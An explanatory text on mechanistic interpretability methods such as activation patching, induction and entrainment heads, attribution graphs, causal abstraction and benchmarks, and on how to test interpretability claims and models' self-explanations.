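The usual method is activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as three runs of the model followed by a comparison:

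1. Clean run: give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the output of the component under study, such as one attention head.
2. Altered run: give it "The Colosseum is in" and record its prediction.
3. Patched run: repeat the altered run, but overwrite the component's output with the saved one.
4. For each run, subtract the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris". Then calculate

effect = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

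Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the altered run and 2 in the patched run. The effect is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so restoring this one component recovers three quarters of the gap between the clean and altered runs. A component with no influence would have an effect of 0.

A score of 0.75 doesn't mean that the component contributes three quarters of the effect, because if one head passes information to another, restoring either may recover the same 0.75. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit differences over probabilities, partly because probabilities can fail to reveal components that make the right answer less likely.

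To trace the effect of a passage, we need two prompts that differ only in that passage. Patching position by position also requires the prompts to have the same number of tokens, so replacing "Japan is in Asia" with "Japan is in Africa" works better than deleting the sentence. For the same reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) patches only prompts with replaced or misspelled words, not those with deleted words or added distractors.

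The substitute also determines which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that represent the language. Similarly, replacing "Asia" with "Africa" can reveal heads that carry the name of the continent, but not a head that responds the same way to every continent, because that head's output doesn't change.

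Zhang and Nanda found that how the input is altered also matters. In GPT-2 XL, they altered a landmark's name by adding random noise to the numbers that represent it or by substituting another landmark's name. The effect of restoring feedforward layers peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added noise, but this peak almost disappeared when they substituted another name.

In GPT-2 small, adding noise made an attention head that helps detect repeated names appear to harm the model's performance. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that ordinary text never produces, a problem that deleting nouns from a context also causes. They recommend substituting similar words instead.

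### Restoring a component or breaking it

The three runs above copy a clean state into the altered run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also copy an altered state into the clean run, which tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the results can differ with a component C that depends on two others, A and B:

| How C works | Restore A in the altered run | Break A in the clean run |
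|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Output fails |
| C needs either A or B | Output recovers | No effect |

In the first case, restoring A changes nothing because B is still altered. The second case has the same structure as the two museum sentences. Breaking A has no effect while B remains, so a researcher who tested only for necessity could conclude that A is irrelevant.

Language models contain components that can partly replace each other. When researchers disable certain attention heads, "backup" heads take over some of their function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backup compensates for about 70% of the loss, so disabling a head might reveal only 30% of its effect.

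Setting a head's output to zero is a cruder way to disable it. As *reward-lens* (2026) notes, this puts the model in an abnormal state by construction, since zero may not resemble any output the head normally produces.

### Induction heads

Olsson and colleagues' 2022 description of induction heads is the best-known precise account of copying inside a model. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head makes B more probable as the next token. This works even for nonsense. In an example that Niu and colleagues repeat, a model whose context contains "Category 40 ids node struction" predicts "struction" when "Category 40 ids node" next appears.

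The usual account involves two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the token just before it and copies information about that token. The list of numbers at "struction" now also records that "node" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "node" has a query that matches any position preceded by "node". It therefore attends to "struction".
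3. The head copies the value at that position, which raises the logit of "struction".

We can check these steps by looking at where the later head attends, changing the token after the first "node", or disabling the earlier head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the last test in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When a head that attends one token back was disabled, a later induction head still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier matches, but it almost completely lost the ability to distinguish those in the right context from the others. The earlier head therefore seems to supply information that the induction head needs when the same token has appeared in several places.

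According to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, the classic induction pattern accounts for less than 2% of attention weight on ordinary prose. Its share of attention's contributions could be larger or smaller.

### The search for entrainment heads

Niu and colleagues wanted to find the heads behind contextual entrainment. Testing heads one at a time would miss combinations, so they searched for a whole set with a method called differentiable masking. Every head gets a switch that either keeps its output or sets it to zero. Gradient descent then adjusts all the switches together to minimise

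loss = (logit of the distracting token − logit of the correct token) + λ × (share of heads switched off)

Gradient descent requires quantities that change smoothly, but a switch is either on or off, so the search uses a smooth approximation of each switch to calculate the gradients. The second term keeps the set small.

They ran the search separately for 15 kinds of facts in Llama-3.1-8B and found between 30 and 110 attention heads each time, or 2.9% to 10.7% of the model's 1,024. They found 36 for capital cities. The table gives the average logits on test prompts about capitals.

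| | All heads on, no added text | All heads on, added text | 36 heads off, no added text | 36 heads off, added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Distracting token | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Difference | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |

The added text raised the distracting token's logit by 4.24 with all heads on, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads off. With those heads off, it still raised the correct token's logit by 1.72, so the model was still using the text.

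Niu and colleagues describe the result as a return to what the model does without the added text, but the difference of 13.20 is well above the original 10.76. The loss function can explain this overshoot, because it rewards any increase in the difference, even beyond the original value. Some of the 36 heads may therefore have been selected because switching them off favours the correct answer for reasons other than undoing the added text's effect.

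Niu and colleagues also checked whether switching off the 36 heads harmed other abilities. Top-3 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's top three, fell by at most 3 percentage points on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation from a few examples. Their evidence for other kinds of facts is harder to interpret because they report identical top-3 and top-10 accuracies for all 15 kinds with the heads switched off, which looks like a copying error.

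When only the top prediction counted, accuracy on the countries of landmarks fell from 72.0% to 54.5%, while accuracy on the languages of countries rose from 37.0% to 60.3%. Niu and colleagues disregard these figures because some questions have several right answers (an apple can be red or green). Their objection to the scores is fair, but changes this large suggest that the heads affect more than entrainment.

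### Whether the heads are specific to one kind of fact

The search doesn't find exactly the same heads each time. In five more runs on capital cities, it selected 60 to 96 heads per run. Any two runs shared 32% to 55% of the heads that either had selected, compared with the 3% to 5% expected by chance. Niu and colleagues suggest that backup heads may explain the differences.

They also conclude that entrainment heads are specific to a kind of fact, because each search found a different set. But on questions about landmarks' continents, switching off the heads found for capitals raised the correct token's lead from 2.51 to 8.14, nearly as much as switching off the heads found for those questions. On questions about which company makes a product, switching off the capital heads raised the lead from 3.62 to 7.42, while switching off the product heads raised it to 16.47.

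Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, examined this overlap in the same model with 19 kinds of facts. They selected 80 heads in each search and measured recovery as

recovery = (rise in the correct token's lead after ablation) / (fall in the lead caused by the added text)

A recovery of 1 means the lead returned to its size without the added text. Heads found by searching one kind of fact had an average recovery of 1.40 on that kind, but heads found by searching a mixture had a slightly higher recovery, 1.46. Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also appeared in at least one of the narrower searches. Heads that the narrower searches rarely selected had a recovery of 0.08.

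So the sets differ, but they seem to share a core. Zheng and Shi also found that randomly chosen heads had a recovery near or below zero, even when they came from the same layers. Their effect persisted when they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from clean runs instead of zeros, so the abnormal state that zeros create can't be the main cause.

Average recoveries above 1 show the same overshoot as Niu and colleagues' results, and Zheng and Shi's loss function also rewards a larger lead without limit. For whole sentences, Liu and Chu modified the search to also compare the model's predictions before and after masking when no text is added. This presumably makes the search less likely to choose heads that are needed for other purposes.

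### Copying with and without a repeated cue

Contextual entrainment doesn't need the repeated cue that an induction head relies on, since even a random word such as "Promotion" becomes more probable after appearing in the context. Niu and colleagues also point out that meaning affects entrainment, whereas Olsson and colleagues found that sequence copying is largely independent of meaning.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed the earlier cue from a set of prompts but left the token to be copied in place. Copying weakened but didn't disappear. They call the remaining copying "parroting", and treat induction and parroting as two behaviours that one head may show.

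They also checked that these heads copy by keeping a head's attention weights fixed and replacing the value at one position with the value for a different token. The head's output shifted towards the new token more than the output of control heads did. Attention weights alone couldn't have shown this, since they were the same in both runs.

This overlap makes the searches harder to interpret. One of Zheng and Shi's prompts is "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". An induction head at the second "is" would attend to the word that followed the first "is", which is "Tokyo". Some of the heads in their shared core could therefore be ordinary induction heads. Repeating the test with only a random word before "The capital of China is" would help distinguish induction heads from the others, because the prompt would contain no earlier "is" for an induction head to match.

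### Why an irrelevant sentence weakens the right answer

Entrainment explains why a distracting token gains probability, and therefore why the right answer loses some, but not why the right answer's own logit sometimes falls. When Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", the logit of "Berlin" fell by 1.1. They traced such effects through five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

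The first test was whether the added sentence disrupts what the model represents about Germany. Early in the computation, feedforward layers add information associated with a question's subject to the list of numbers at the subject's position. Adding an irrelevant sentence left this information effectively unchanged. The same layers also add information associated with "Computers" at that word's position, and some attention heads copy content from there to the last position.

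They then replaced the outputs of all the attention heads in the middle layers, at the last position, with outputs from a run without the added sentence. This reversed 41% to 90% of the drop in the correct answer's logit. Stopping the same heads from attending to the added sentence raised the logit by at most 0.17, so direct attention to that sentence can't be the only cause of the change in their outputs. Replacing the outputs also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a sentence that stated the answer, so the replacement doesn't remove only harmful effects.

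To find more specific heads, they gave each head a score that is high if the head attends to the irrelevant sentence and contributes less to the correct answer than it did without that sentence. They call the highest-scoring heads "intrusion heads". These heads contribute less to the correct answer by definition, but they also found that the loss came from the heads copying less from the question. The part of each head's output that came from the irrelevant sentence promoted words related to the distractor, but had almost no direct effect on the correct answer.

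Adding a sentence to the context can lower a token's logit even if the sentence contains no evidence against that token, because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose a head gives "Germany" a weight of 0.5 and this adds 2 to the logit of "Berlin". If adding "Computers are useful" lowers that weight to 0.3, the head adds only 1.2 to the logit, assuming the value at "Germany" stays the same.

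Based on this explanation, one possible intervention is to stop these heads from attending to the added text. If a head gives the added text a total attention weight of a, blocking that attention removes the added text's contribution to the head's output and multiplies the rest by 1 / (1 − a). With a = 0.4, the question's contribution grows by two thirds.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues used factual questions to choose about ten attention heads per model, then tested the same heads on four other tasks, including mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences. In four of the models, blocking these heads recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy. Blocking a set of about 20, which included heads that also read useful context, recovered only 31%. Someone must mark which text is context, and the blocking applies to useful passages too. In the tests, the models still kept most of the benefit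 of useful passages, apparently because mostly different heads read them.

Replacing the model's entire state at the last position, in one layer, with the state from a clean run recovered 98%. This is limited evidence about location, because we would expect nearly complete recovery whichever heads caused the damage. The model computes its answer from the last position, and a clean state there already includes the effects of every earlier layer.

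### Function vectors

Some heads carry information about a task instead of a particular word. If a prompt lists "hot → cold" and "tall → short" and then gives "big →", a model can answer "small" without copying anything. Todd and colleagues averaged the outputs of a few heads over many such prompts to get a list of numbers, which they call a function vector. When a prompt has no examples, adding this vector to the model's state can make the model perform the task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also credits the discovery to Hendel and colleagues.

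Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models by ablating each kind. Learning from examples in the prompt depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. But many of these heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

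### Attribution graphs

One head may carry several kinds of information at once. Attribution graphs divide the computation into smaller units called features, each of which is meant to represent one property of the text. To build a graph for a prompt:

1. Train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate each feedforward layer. It represents the layer's work with a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time.
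2. Run the prompt, record the active features, and freeze the attention weights at their values in that run.
3. Compute the strength of the link from each active feature to each later one and to the output logits.
4. Remove the weakest features and links.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) freezes the attention weights and the other nonlinear steps, then calculates the strength of the link between two features by multiplying what the earlier feature writes, the fraction of it that the frozen model passes on, and how strongly the later feature responds. If the earlier feature writes 2 units in some direction, half of that arrives, and the later feature responds with 3 per unit, the strength of the link is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

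For the Greece prompt, a graph might contain a feature for "Asia" at the end of "Japan is in Asia", linked to a later feature that raises the logits of continents. A person still has to interpret the graph. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, human experts worked out the final circuit from it.

A graph also leaves out a good deal of the model's computation. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* keeps enough features to account for 80% of the effect on the final logit, and enough links to account for 95% of the effect of all links. Both percentages describe the model with transcoders in place of its feedforward layers, so they don't include anything the transcoders failed to reproduce.

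Freezing attention is probably a more serious limitation for describing context use. A graph can show that information from "Computers" reached the end of the prompt, but it can't show why a head attended to "Computers". In Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues' experiments, "Berlin" lost support because attention moved away from the question, and a graph wouldn't explain that shift.

Researchers can test a graph by changing a feature in the original model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) mentions a study by Hanna and Ameisen of whether models plan rhymes in advance. In that study, a feature counts as a plan only if it predicts the rhyming word before the model writes it and affects which word the model writes.

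### What internal evidence adds

Behavioural experiments can show that "Berlin" became less probable after a sentence about computers, but they can't easily show whether the model no longer represented the relevant facts about Germany or still represented them but used them less at the last position. Measurements of internal states can distinguish these possibilities. They call for different remedies, because redirecting attention to the question would not restore facts that the model no longer represented.

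Evidence from inside the model also has a limited scope. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result holds only for the prompts that produced it. A head may do something else on untested prompts, and another internal account may fit the same results.

A name like "entrainment head" is a hypothesis about what the head does. Niu and colleagues selected their heads by the effect of switching them off, but the name also implies that the heads' function is to promote earlier tokens. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues looked for heads that weaken the right answer after irrelevant text. None of their 20 highest-scoring heads was among the entrainment heads, so a researcher who assumed that entrainment heads were "the distraction heads" would have missed all 20.

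Two names can also refer to the same component. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue abstract patterns instead of repeating particular tokens, and concludes that their outputs can count as function vectors. "Induction head" suggests that the head continues a sequence, while "function vector" suggests that it represents a task.

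We can test a head's name by using the name to predict how the head will behave on prompts that weren't used to find it. An entrainment head should raise the logit of a random word such as "Promotion" wherever that word appears in the context, and switching the head off should remove most of the increase. If switching it off also stopped the model from finding answers in a passage, "entrainment head" would be too narrow a name.

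## Checking whether a description holds

A description of a model's outputs needs the same kind of test as a name like "entrainment head", because a description that fits only the results it was based on may be worth very little. A good description should outperform a simple baseline and predict the model's behavior in unseen contexts and under new interventions. It should also hold under reasonable changes of wording, unit and metric, and state where it applies.

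### How a description can fail

If a simpler rule predicts just as well, the description adds nothing. For example, if an irrelevant sentence changes 5% of a model's answers, the rule "the answer stays the same" is right 95% of the time, so a detailed account with 94% accuracy predicts worse than that rule. For claims about internals, the usual baseline is the same number of randomly chosen components. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) also recommends repeating the analysis after randomising the labels or the model's weights. If an account of a circuit fits the randomised model equally well, it can't be describing what the original model learned.

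Held-out contexts have to differ from the original ones in the ways the description treats as irrelevant. A rule based on sentences about Mary and John may perfectly predict the model's behavior on new sentences about Mary and John but fail on sentences about Juana and Kristi, which only a test with new names would reveal.

New interventions test something else. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates associations from the effects of interventions and from counterfactuals, to claims about models. "This head controls copying" is a claim about an intervention, so attention weights alone can't support it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists four tests of the claim that a set of components S produces a behaviour B:

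| Test | Procedure | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate S | B weakens no more than after ablating random components |
| Sufficiency | Keep S and replace everything else with reference activations | B survives no better than with a random set of the same size |
| Interchange | Swap S's activations between prompts that call for different behaviours | The output doesn't follow the swap |
| Specificity | Measure the effect on other behaviours | They change as much as B does |

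At least one of these interventions should be new. If the researcher chose S because ablating it weakened B, we would expect S to pass the necessity test on the same prompts.

Small changes to the set-up can make an effect disappear. For example, the probability of "Asia" might rise after "Japan is in Asia" but not after "Asia contains Japan". The original measurement would still be correct, but it would be wrong to claim a general effect when it appears with only one wording, unit or measure.

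Even an accurate score is hard to interpret unless its scope is stated. Suppose a circuit reproduces a model's answer for 95% of prompts with common names and 60% of prompts with rare ones. It scores 77.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each, and 91.5% on one where 90% of the prompts have common names. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) therefore defines such a score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions.

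Asiaee's method also accounts for the fact that researchers may check the score as the data come in. If they stop as soon as the score passes a threshold, it will sometimes have passed by chance. In tests on GPT-2 small and on models of handwritten digits, the method showed that the data didn't support some apparent differences between interpretability methods.

### An evidence record for repetition

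Take the claim "repeating a token raises its probability" and the context "The minister reached Paris on Monday. Reporters in Paris met her. On Friday she will leave". To measure the effect of the second "Paris", we replace it with "suits" and compare the probability of "Paris" as the next token. A complete record of the evidence could look like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A second occurrence of a token in the context raises its probability as the next token. |
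| Prediction | The log-probability of "Paris" is higher with two occurrences than with one. |
| Comparison | The same context with an unrelated word in place of the second occurrence, so that the length stays the same. |
| Controls | Put "France" in that place, to test for an effect of topic. Repeat some other word, to test whether any repetition raises "Paris". |
| Held-out test | Estimate the size of the rise from half of the documents. Predict log-probabilities in the other half, for different tokens, and compare the errors with those of a rule based on frequency alone. |
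| Refuting result | The average change is zero or negative, "France" raises "Paris" just as much, or the frequency rule predicts equally well. |
| Permitted conclusion | In this model and this kind of text, a second occurrence usually raises a token's probability. The result doesn't identify the components responsible. |

Earlier studies make the claim plausible but don't prove it. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that when a model received the same sentence 100 times in a row, the probability of the sentence's tokens rose as the copies accumulated. But each copy also repeats the words before each token, so an induction head could produce that rise.

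*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) supports the idea that models learn the effect from documents that repeat words. In English Wikipedia, the more often a word had appeared in the preceding text, the more likely it was to come next. Part of this pattern may arise because words that appear ten times within about a thousand tokens are mostly words that are common in any text. They would often come next even if their earlier occurrences made no difference, so the record includes a frequency baseline.

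Suppose we run the held-out test. The frequency rule predicts a token's log-probability from how common the token is in the training data. The repetition rule adds a fixed bonus of 1.1 for the token's second occurrence. We estimated this bonus from the first half of the documents. The table gives invented results for 1,000 held-out contexts.

| Class of token | Contexts | Average change from the second occurrence | Average error, frequency rule | Average error, repetition rule |
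|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 300 | +1.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Other nouns | 300 | +1.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Verbs and adjectives | 200 | +0.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Function words | 200 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| All | 1,000 | +1.1 | 1.86 | 1.49 |

The repetition rule has the lower error overall, but for function words it does much worse than frequency alone. A second "the" gives the model very little information about what comes next. So we can't draw the recorded conclusion for all tokens. We could restrict the claim to content words, but because these results prompted the restriction, we would need to test the restricted claim on another set of unseen contexts.

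Frequency is also a weak baseline. *Neural Language Modeling With Implicit Cache Pointers* (2020) describes a component that copies recent words and learns which words are "bursty", or especially likely to recur. A rule that gives every repeated word the same bonus would probably predict less well than that component. This would show that a fixed bonus poorly describes how much a repeated word's probability rises, but it wouldn't refute the claim that the probability rises, since the component raises it too.

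Even a well-supported record would not identify the mechanism. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues that distinct mechanisms sustain repetition in language models, so two equal rises in probability may have different causes.

### Two readings of one small network

Several incompatible internal accounts may pass the same tests. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data could determine one set of parameters. By analogy, an internal account is identifiable if no incompatible account meets the same criteria.

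A tiny network is meant to compute XOR, which means it should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It has two internal units, a and b. Unit a adds the inputs, and unit b subtracts 0.5 from their sum, with a minimum of zero. The output is 3a − 4b, which counts as "on" if it is above 0.5.

| Inputs | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One on | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
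| Both on | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Two descriptions match every value in the table. In the first, a detects "at least one input is on" (any value above 0), b detects "both are on" (a value of 1.5), and the output is "a but not b". In the second, a detects "both are on" (a value of 2), b detects "at least one is on" (any value above 0), and the output is "b but not a".

Patching distinguishes the two readings. If we run the network with one input on but set a to 0, its value when both inputs are off, the output becomes 0 − 2 = −2, which counts as off. This is what should happen if a detects "at least one". If a detected "both", the patch would have no effect, because "both are on" was already false. The second reading is therefore wrong, although it fits all the ordinary inputs.

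### When patching leaves many accounts

Patching doesn't always leave a single account. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to list all its circuits, meaning parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output. They looked for explanations in two ways:

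- Starting from circuits, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each had an average of 535.8 readings as a combination of logic gates, or about 45,500 in total.
- Starting from two algorithms for XOR, they looked for units that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings for which every patch had the predicted effect, and these included mappings for both algorithms.

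The 159 mappings are a more serious result than the first total, because they had already passed the patching test. The readings in the first total only had to match the units' activations on ordinary inputs, as both readings of the tiny network do, and patching might have ruled out many of them.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search with hidden layers of two to five units. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because each unit had less freedom.

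XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for choosing between explanations. Researchers can test a language model on far more prompts, but it also has far more components. Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a larger network that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

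### Causal abstraction and unlimited mappings

Causal abstraction formally defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Roughly, the network's internal states must map onto the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect on the output as changing the matching variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this condition is too easy to meet if the mapping can be as complicated as we like.

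One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Juana and Kristi met at the bar. Kristi gave the mango to", which should end with "Juana". A simple algorithm has one variable, whether the giver is the person who came first or second in the opening sentence, and it answers with the other person. To test whether a model implements this algorithm:

1. Run the model on two such sentences and save the internal state at one layer from each run.
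2. Apply a reversible function φ to both states. It turns each state into a new list of numbers, in which certain positions stand for the algorithm's variable.
3. Copy those positions from one list into the other, reverse φ, and let the model finish its run.
4. Check whether the model gives the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap.

The share of swaps that pass the last step is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Researchers train φ to make this share as high as possible.

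The trouble is that φ can do the algorithm's work itself. If the internal state still contains all the information in the prompt, a powerful φ can calculate who the giver is and store the result in the chosen positions. When we reverse φ after a swap, it can produce whatever internal state makes the model give the required answer. Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect φ exists for any network and any algorithm under five assumptions:

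- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The experiments succeeded even without the last assumption. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was 100% for every model with random weights, though these models had learned nothing. The largest model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a φ with eight layers gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout the model's training. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a model uses the algorithm, unless something limits what φ can do.

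### Restricting the mapping and testing new cases

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, which can combine and rotate the numbers in a state but can't perform elaborate calculations. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy tracked the model's own performance fairly closely. So under this restriction, a successful mapping does provide some information about the model.

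However, restricting the mappings to linear ones also assumes that models store information linearly, and there is evidence that some information isn't stored that way. Sutter and colleagues tend to think the assumption holds for their task but say they can't justify this formally. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did, so even linear mappings may learn part of the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that the right restriction may differ between tasks and between biological and artificial systems.

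Testing on new cases seems a better safeguard, because it doesn't require knowing in advance how the model stores information. The proof shows that a perfect φ exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that the learned version will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ with one set of names and tested it with another, accuracy was low. The high scores had depended on the same names appearing in both sets. This failure is evidence against that particular φ, but the model might still use the algorithm.

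Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic reply: accept several explanations as long as each lets us predict and control the model. That seems reasonable if the explanations agree about every case anyone will test. If they disagree about a case, we can test the model on it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that may choose a word's gender from information about gender or from a person's profession. Both explanations can be reproducible, and only predictions outside the original data can decide between them. For example, we could test the model on a sentence about a male nurse.

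Some explanations that seem to compete may also be the same explanation in a different form. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. They give an algorithm for estimating whether two models share an interpretation without first having to state that interpretation. They also note that the field has no precise definition of a valid interpretation, so it is unclear how many of the explanations in the XOR network are distinct.

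### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers can compare interpretability methods fairly only if they test them on the same models, prompts and patches. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared set of prompts and patches for GPT-2 small and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its tasks include completing sentences about two people, addition, and multiple-choice questions.

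One half of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. The researchers keep between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections, replace the rest with their values from a different prompt, and calculate

faithfulness = (logit difference with the circuit − with nothing kept) / (logit difference with the full model − with nothing kept)

A value of 1 means the circuit gives the right answer as much of an advantage as the full model does. The main score is the average distance from 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. For GPT-2 small on the sentences about two people, random circuits scored 0.75, and circuits found by the best methods scored 0.02 to 0.03. But a good score shows only that the circuits behave like the full model, and in Méloux and colleagues' XOR network, 85 different circuits matched the full model perfectly.

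Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit to check whether a method finds the right connections. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.81 and random choice 0.44. Patching each connection exactly scored only 0.28, although it was one of the best methods for GPT-2 small. The researchers suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow. Patching one connection at a time may also give a poor estimate of what happens when several change together.

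The other half tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular variable, such as the continent a city is on or the carried digit in an addition. The measure is again interchange-intervention accuracy. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over its layers. The last row comes from a follow-up competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

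| Part of the internal state that the researcher swaps | Continent | Country | Language | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 |
| Selected individual units | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 |
| Linear directions trained for the variable | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 |
| The same with a nonlinear step | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 |

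A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's internal state as many features, only a few of which are active at once. In these tests, the features did no better than individual units, though many researchers use such features to interpret models. No method did well on the carried digit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no variable for it, or may represent it in a form these methods can't find.

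The nonlinear step raised the scores for cities by 9 to 12 points. Given Sutter and colleagues' results, some of this gain may come from the method itself learning the variable. Arad and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask for more controls. A simple control is to run the method on a model with random weights. If the score stayed high, it wouldn't be evidence about the trained model.

The benchmark tests whether methods can find a circuit or variable. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that it doesn't test explanations of what the parts of a circuit do, and introduces a benchmark that does. The new benchmark uses circuits that implement known programs, so there is a correct explanation to compare with, which is not the case for an ordinary language model.

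### Asking the model which text it used

It would be much easier to ask a chatbot which sentence led to its answer. The reply may be right, but it is another output that depends on the context. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) represents an answer Y and its explanation Z as

Y = f(X, U_Y) and Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

where X is the prompt and the U terms are hidden influences, such as the model's biases. The explanation can depend on the answer, so a model can produce a plausible reason for an answer without using any information about what caused it.

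We can treat a model's explanation of its answer as a prediction. If the explanation cites the second sentence of the context, deleting that sentence should make the answer less likely, and deleting a sentence it doesn't cite should have a smaller effect. If deleting the cited sentence has no effect, the explanation could still be right, because another sentence may state the same fact.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) compares reports with interventions in this way. The researchers removed parts of Qwen3-8B's input or patched its internal states, and recorded whether its answer changed and what it changed to. They then trained Qwen3-8B itself and Llama-3.1-8B to predict these results. They also tested Qwen3-8B without this training.

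If most interventions leave the answer unchanged, always predicting "no change" would again be right most of the time. The researchers therefore scored this part of the prediction with F1, which combines the share of predicted changes that happen with the share of actual changes that the model predicted. A model that never correctly predicts a change has an F1 of zero.

Llama-3.1-8B has no access to Qwen3-8B's internal states, but it can learn from the training examples what kinds of text tend to affect Qwen's answers. The comparison therefore tests whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself. The study reports that training a model to explain itself takes less data than the alternatives, which is some evidence of one. This doesn't show that the model inspects its earlier computation, because Qwen could also predict its answer to a shortened prompt by working out what it would answer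 without the missing text.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests whether such predictions are merely memorised. The researchers trained a model to say how its answer would change if they removed a cue, using training answers that were correct for its original behaviour. Since training can also change the model's behaviour, they compared its explanations with both its old and new behaviour. They report that the explanations changed with its behaviour even though the training answers stayed the same, which memorisation alone wouldn't produce.

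It is also hard to prove that a model's explanation has no access to the real cause of its decision. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports experiments on prompts in which an authority endorses a wrong answer. The researchers first confirmed that this statement influenced the model's decision, then used three methods to look for its influence on the computation behind the explanation. None found evidence that survived the controls. The researchers conclude only that these interventions, in these places and at these strengths, found no influence. They looked in the layer where the statement was easiest to detect, but the model may use the information somewhere else.

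## How tests of human-like processing differ

All the tests in the previous section compare a description with the model it describes. A claim that a model processes text the way people do is also a claim about people, so testing it requires human data. Even then, a match between a model's outputs and people's behaviour may have several explanations.

### Evidence for a shared process

Suppose two pupils both answer 400 when asked for 25 × 16. One adds 25 sixteen times, and the other turns the problem into 100 × 4. Both methods give the same answer to every problem of this kind, so the answers can't show which one a pupil uses. Response times can help distinguish them, because changing the problem to 25 × 32 about doubles the first pupil's time but hardly affects the second's.

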